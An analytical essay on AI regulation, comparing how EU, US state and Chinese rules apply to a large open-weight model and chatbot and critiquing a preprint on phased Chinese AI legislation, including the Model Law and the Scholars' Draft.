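A company that releases an open-source model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, because the Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. If it fails to persuade the Commission, it must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

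Hacker objected that this threshold is too high, because smaller models keep getting more powerful. It can also be arbitrary. If the company had stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would probably have needed only the copyright policy and the data summary for a model that was nearly as good. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to justify doing so.

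These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For open weights, a withdrawal order can take down the download page but not the copies already downloaded. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from June 2026, gives the company little relief at this step. According to *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控* (East China University of Political Science and Law, 2026), it postponed two classes of duties for high-risk systems, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

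California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't cover the model because its threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. A successor trained with ten times the computation would exceed it. The company, whose revenue is above $500 million, would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a transparency report when it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Open-weight models are not exempt, since letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and also requires a safety framework, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires a company to get permission before publishing a model.

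China's rules become strict when a company opens a chatbot to the public. If the chatbot could influence opinion, it needs a security assessment and a filing. According to Jernite and colleagues, the filing covers the model's size, architecture and core logic, the sources and legality of the training data, the filtering of harmful material, and the ratio of Chinese to foreign data. The company also has to test the model on a standard set of sensitive prompts.

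In the EU, the company can open an ordinary chatbot without prior approval. It has to tell users that they are talking to an AI and, under rules that the Act scheduled for August 2026, mark the output as artificial in machine-readable form. If an employer uses the chatbot to screen job applicants, the heavier duties for high-risk systems also apply, but they take effect later than originally planned. For the chatbot, China is the strict parent and the EU is closer to the night watchman, the reverse of how Ling and Ma label them.

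In the United States, SB 53 adds little at this stage because its duties apply to the model. The company may also have to publish information about its training data under another California law, AB 2013, which Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging in court. Jernite and colleagues say that compliance with state disclosure laws like AB 2013 has often been "formal rather than substantive".

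## Whether China should pass a single AI law

China has strict rules for chatbots but no general AI law. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues argue that such a law is worth having but that China should work toward it in phases, and they recommend three strategies.

First, courts and agencies would adapt existing law by interpreting older statutes to settle new disputes, as the Beijing Internet Court did when it applied ordinary copyright law to an AI-generated image. Next, the central government would delegate power to local governments, which would test rules on a small scale and supply evidence for national standards. Finally, lawmakers would pass small, targeted laws for urgent problems while gradually developing a general law. The proposal includes no timetable and no test for deciding when the general law is ready.

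In a footnote, they credit these strategies to a news report by Fan Wenyang, dated 11 July 2024, whose headline cites an unnamed expert on "phased legislative approaches". The expert was very probably Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which works for the national legislature's standing committee. Geopolitechs (2024) reports that Wang gave a keynote speech on the AI law in Beijing that day. The next day, MLex's *Top Chinese legislative official calls for cautious, phased approach to AI law* (2024) summarised the speech in almost the same words as Fan's headline. If so, the academics adopted an idea that came from inside the legislature, and any later resemblance between their proposal and official policy is poor evidence of their influence.

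### Driverless cars as the worked case

The preprint's main example of phasing is driverless cars. At first the government mostly supported research. In December 2017, Beijing issued China's first local rules for road tests. (This date comes from the preprint's table; the main text gives 2018.) Shanghai followed in February 2018 with more detailed rules on who could apply, what would get a test suspended and who was liable for an accident. That April, three ministries issued national rules for road tests.

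In 2021 China adopted a national standard defining the levels of driving automation, which gave developers and regulators a common vocabulary. The ministries also extended their rules that year from road tests to trial services carrying passengers and freight. In June 2022 Shenzhen passed the first Chinese legislation written specifically for self-driving cars, which gave them a clear legal basis for using its roads. In November 2023 four ministries launched a national pilot for cars at levels 3 and 4, which can drive themselves under set conditions. By August 2024 the police had issued 16,000 test licences, and more than 400 driverless cars in Wuhan had completed 1.58 million trips.

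The authorities have since repealed the early test rules of Beijing, Shanghai and the ministries. Trial documents are much easier to repeal than statutes, which is a decent argument for a phased approach.

But the history only partly fits the theory. The national test rules came just four months after Beijing's, too soon for the ministries to have learned much from local experience. The final phase had also not arrived when the authors wrote. An amendment to the road traffic law proposed in April 2021 addressed driverless cars, but the division of liability between car and driver still needed work, and the amendment was still only a proposal in late 2024.

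Cars also suit local testing unusually well because Shenzhen can restrict test cars to certain streets. It can't confine a chatbot to the city, and a model whose weights are published online during a local trial is available everywhere.

The preprint also describes a less successful case, that of robo-advisers, programs that recommend investments. They appeared in China in 2014 under lax rules. Many failed after 2016, and regulators then tightened the rules so much that nearly all robo-advisers run by third-party companies shut down. Starting with light rules evidently doesn't guarantee that regulators will adjust them gently.

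### The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft

Two groups of experts have already drafted complete AI laws. A group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the Model Law, publishing version 1.0 in August 2023 and version 2.0 in April 2024. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers. Zhang Linghan and six colleagues wrote the rival Scholars' Draft, published in March 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a translation of it, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan both later signed the *Science* article with Zhu.

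Zhu is closer to one of these groups than the preprint suggests. The next version, Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, was issued in June 2025. Its 30 listed creators include Yue Zhu and names matching all four of the preprint's other authors. A 2021 book on AI governance also lists Zhou Hui and Zhu among its authors. By mid-2025, Zhu had apparently helped to write a full AI law with a permit system, so it would be wrong to count Zhu among the opponents of a general law. This work is compatible with phasing, because a model text can guide a slow legislative process even if no one enacts it soon.

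The table below compares the Scholars' Draft with version 1.0 of the Model Law, as translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The notes on version 2.0 come from Zhou Hui's contribution to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a collection of short essays, mostly by people who drafted either text. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many tasks.

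| Question | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A permit before developing or offering anything on the negative list; other providers file within 10 working days of launch (in 2.0, only above a certain number of users) | No general permit; providers of critical AI register within 7 working days of being told that they are on the list |
| Regulator | A National AI Office takes the lead | Existing agencies, each in its own field, under a coordination mechanism |
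| Liability | A developer or provider that breached its duties pays for the harm unless it proves that it was not at fault | For ordinary AI, the provider pays if it breached its duties; for critical AI, it pays unless it proves that it was not at fault |
| Advanced models | Every foundation model needs risk management, a mainly external supervisory body and an annual report | Foundation models above a certain scale are critical AI; general-purpose AI needs regular safety assessments |
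| Free, open-source AI | Support for open-source platforms and communities (2.0 adds reduced liability under some conditions) | Outside the law |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

The two drafts differ most for a company that is just starting. If its product is on the Model Law's negative list, the company needs a permit before it can begin development. It must be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. The regulator has 45 days to decide after accepting a complete application, with a possible 10-day extension. Under the Scholars' Draft, the same company could develop and launch its product first. Once the authorities designated the product as critical AI, the company would have to set up a security management body, appoint a responsible person, prepare an emergency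 plan and assess the risks at least once a year.

The Model Law's strictness would depend on what goes on the list, which version 1.0 leaves to the regulator. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the translation, made this point in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The law would be light if the regulator listed a handful of dangerous uses, and very heavy if it listed every public chatbot.

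### Where the preprint's summary goes wrong

In their preprint, Wang and colleagues present the Model Law as centralised and precautionary and the Scholars' Draft as flexible and friendly to innovation. They are right about the permits and the regulator, but they exaggerate the contrast. Article 42 of the Scholars' Draft requires all developers and providers to assess security risks before they offer a product and again after any significant change, although Wang and colleagues write that the draft requires compliance only after an entity has been designated as critical AI. Other articles require everyone to report major security incidents and all providers to label AI output. Article 49 preserves the licences that other laws demand, and Article 75 requires licences for driverless cars. The Scholars' Draft also has a higher maximum fine than the Model Law.

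The authors also make a smaller error about liability. They say that the Scholars' Draft holds *developers* of critical AI responsible unless they can prove otherwise, but Article 85 puts this burden on the *provider*. Suppose a lab builds a diagnostic model, a software company sells it to hospitals and a wrong diagnosis injures a patient. Under Article 85, the software company has to prove that it was not at fault. The lab might still be liable under other rules, but it doesn't start with the burden of proof.

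The most important omission is Article 77 of the Scholars' Draft, the clause that bears most directly on extreme risks. It requires developers of general-purpose AI to make their systems safe through "value alignment", which roughly means making the systems' behaviour match human values. Developers must also assess safety regularly and report the results to the authorities. The draft defines general-purpose AI as having broad cognitive capabilities that apply in many fields, which would cover today's leading models.

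Article 95, however, excludes free and open-source AI from the law entirely. Read literally, it would let a developer escape Article 77 by making its model free and open-source, however capable the model was. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, defends the exclusion in the 2024 essays, arguing that open-source providers can hardly control what others do with their models and that extra duties would damage the open-source ecosystem. The first point is true, but it is a reason to check a dangerous model before release. The drafters also may not have meant the exclusion so broadly, because Article 90 separately exempts open-source foundation models from joint liability, which would be pointless if the law never applied to them.

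The Model Law's approach looks better here. Version 2.0 offers open-source providers reduced liability "under certain conditions", and a safety test could be one of them. Zhou and colleagues describe further open-source incentives in version 3.0 and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. Zhu is one of version 3.0's 30 creators, so it may be a better guide to Zhu's preferences than the preprint, though readers can't tell which creators wanted which clauses.

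### The case for a general law soon

Zhou Hui mainly objects that the present rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits their scope and the means of enforcing them. Zhou also wants a single authority, to avoid what Chinese officials call "nine dragons managing the water", where many agencies regulate the same thing.

Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and another drafter of the Scholars' Draft, reports in the same collection that companies struggle to tell how the assessment of large models relates to ethics review, and that the two partly duplicate each other. Cheng wants a law to create one system of assessment and review. Many small companies barely know the current rules, so treating all companies equally can give an advantage to big competitors with lawyers.

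Cheng's other argument is about data. Chinese developers train mostly on foreign open-source datasets, partly because copyright keeps them from using good domestic material, including the academic database CNKI. Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft would let them train on copyrighted works without permission or payment, as long as the use differs from the original purpose and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. The CAC couldn't create this exception by itself, because an agency regulation can't override a statute.

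*人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (Xu and Zhang, 2024), written from outside the drafting groups, finds five faults in current Chinese AI legislation: unclear goals, an incomplete structure, uncertainty about who regulates, rigid methods and gaps in jurisdiction. It proposes a general law combined with specific ones.

Phasing can address some of these problems well. A short amendment to the copyright law would deal with training data without a general AI law. Narrow rules can also remove some of the overlap, as the filing waiver in the April 2026 ethics measures does. Phasing is much less useful for settling who is in charge. A court ruling or a pilot in Shenzhen can't decide which national agency should lead, and agencies rarely volunteer to give up power. This is the best argument for a general law soon, and the preprint doesn't really answer it. The preprint acknowledges that coherence between sectors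 remains a challenge. Its third strategy is meant to maintain that coherence while lawmakers respond to urgent problems, but it doesn't specify which agency would lead in the meantime.

### The case for waiting

Yao Xu of Fudan University warns that AI is developing so quickly that a rushed law may fail to keep up and have little effect. In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao argues that the wider effects of many new things become visible only after about ten years, and recommends "moving fast in small steps".

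*中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, objects instead that people who want early, strict and comprehensive regulation tend to treat AI as one thing, although its risks vary with the stage of the technology, its abilities and its uses. A law built around a list of fears could therefore miss how the technology is developing. The essay criticizes this kind of law but doesn't reject AI legislation as such.

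The history of China's privacy law gives some support to those who would wait. Graham Webster recounts in DigiChina's discussion that a government office asked scholars for a draft, which they finished in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. By the time officials returned to it, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft survived in the statute that took effect in 2021. The EU had a similar problem much sooner, and had to postpone some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems within two years of adopting it. But waiting also left people in China without a general privacy statute for 16 years longer than if a law had passed in 2005, even though that law would have needed amendments.

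Supporters of phasing can accept most of Yao's argument, since they also want small steps. They reply that waiting to understand AI fully would mean waiting forever, and that narrow laws can deal with urgent harms in the meantime. This is persuasive for harms like AI-assisted fraud, where lawmakers can see the problem and correct a bad rule. It is less persuasive for extreme risks, because small steps rely on lawmakers learning from mistakes, and a mistake there could allow the catastrophe that regulation is meant to prevent.

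Zheng Zhifeng, who also helped write the Scholars' Draft, argues in the 2024 essays that no single AI law can solve every problem. Zheng suggests a general law that would settle the principles and the points on which people already agree, and says lawmakers should deliberately leave the rest to later laws on data, driverless cars, medicine and other subjects.

The disagreement with the preprint is therefore mostly about order. Zheng would pass the framework first and add the details later, while Wang and colleagues would start with the individual pieces. Zheng's order seems better for choosing a regulator, because someone has to be responsible for adding the details. The preprint's more cautious approach makes more sense for technical thresholds, which go out of date quickly.

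### Chinese AI legislation up to December 2026

The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues took this as a sustained commitment, but Geopolitechs notes that the 2024 plan listed it as a "preparatory project", which is weaker than a bill ready for submission. The legislature's 2024 plan mentioned only projects related to the healthy development of AI. AI remained on the legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026, still without a published official draft.

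In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan that call for better AI laws, regulations and policies, as Cao (2026) reports in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. China could follow these recommendations by passing either a single AI law or several narrower ones.

In April 2026, MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reported on a journal article in which Wang Hongyu built on the 2024 speech. Wang signalled new priorities but largely kept to the same position.

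The strongest sign of a general AI law came in May 2026, when the State Council made a statement on comprehensive AI legislation. The *Twenty-First Century* essay, published the next month, treats it as settled that China will go ahead with drafting. In September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes. On 3 November the state's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

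So far, China's approach looks much more like phasing than like a quick general law. The court's guidance fits the preprint's first strategy closely. The recent rules on labelling AI content and on services that imitate human interaction fit the third more loosely, because they are agency regulations rather than small laws. Local experiments are the weakest match because, according to the preprint itself, local AI regulations outside driverless cars mostly repeat national rules, leaving the central government little to learn from them.

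The May and November statements suggest that officials do eventually want a general law. But an undecided government would have left a fairly similar record, with AI on every annual plan, ministries regulating in the meantime and no public draft.
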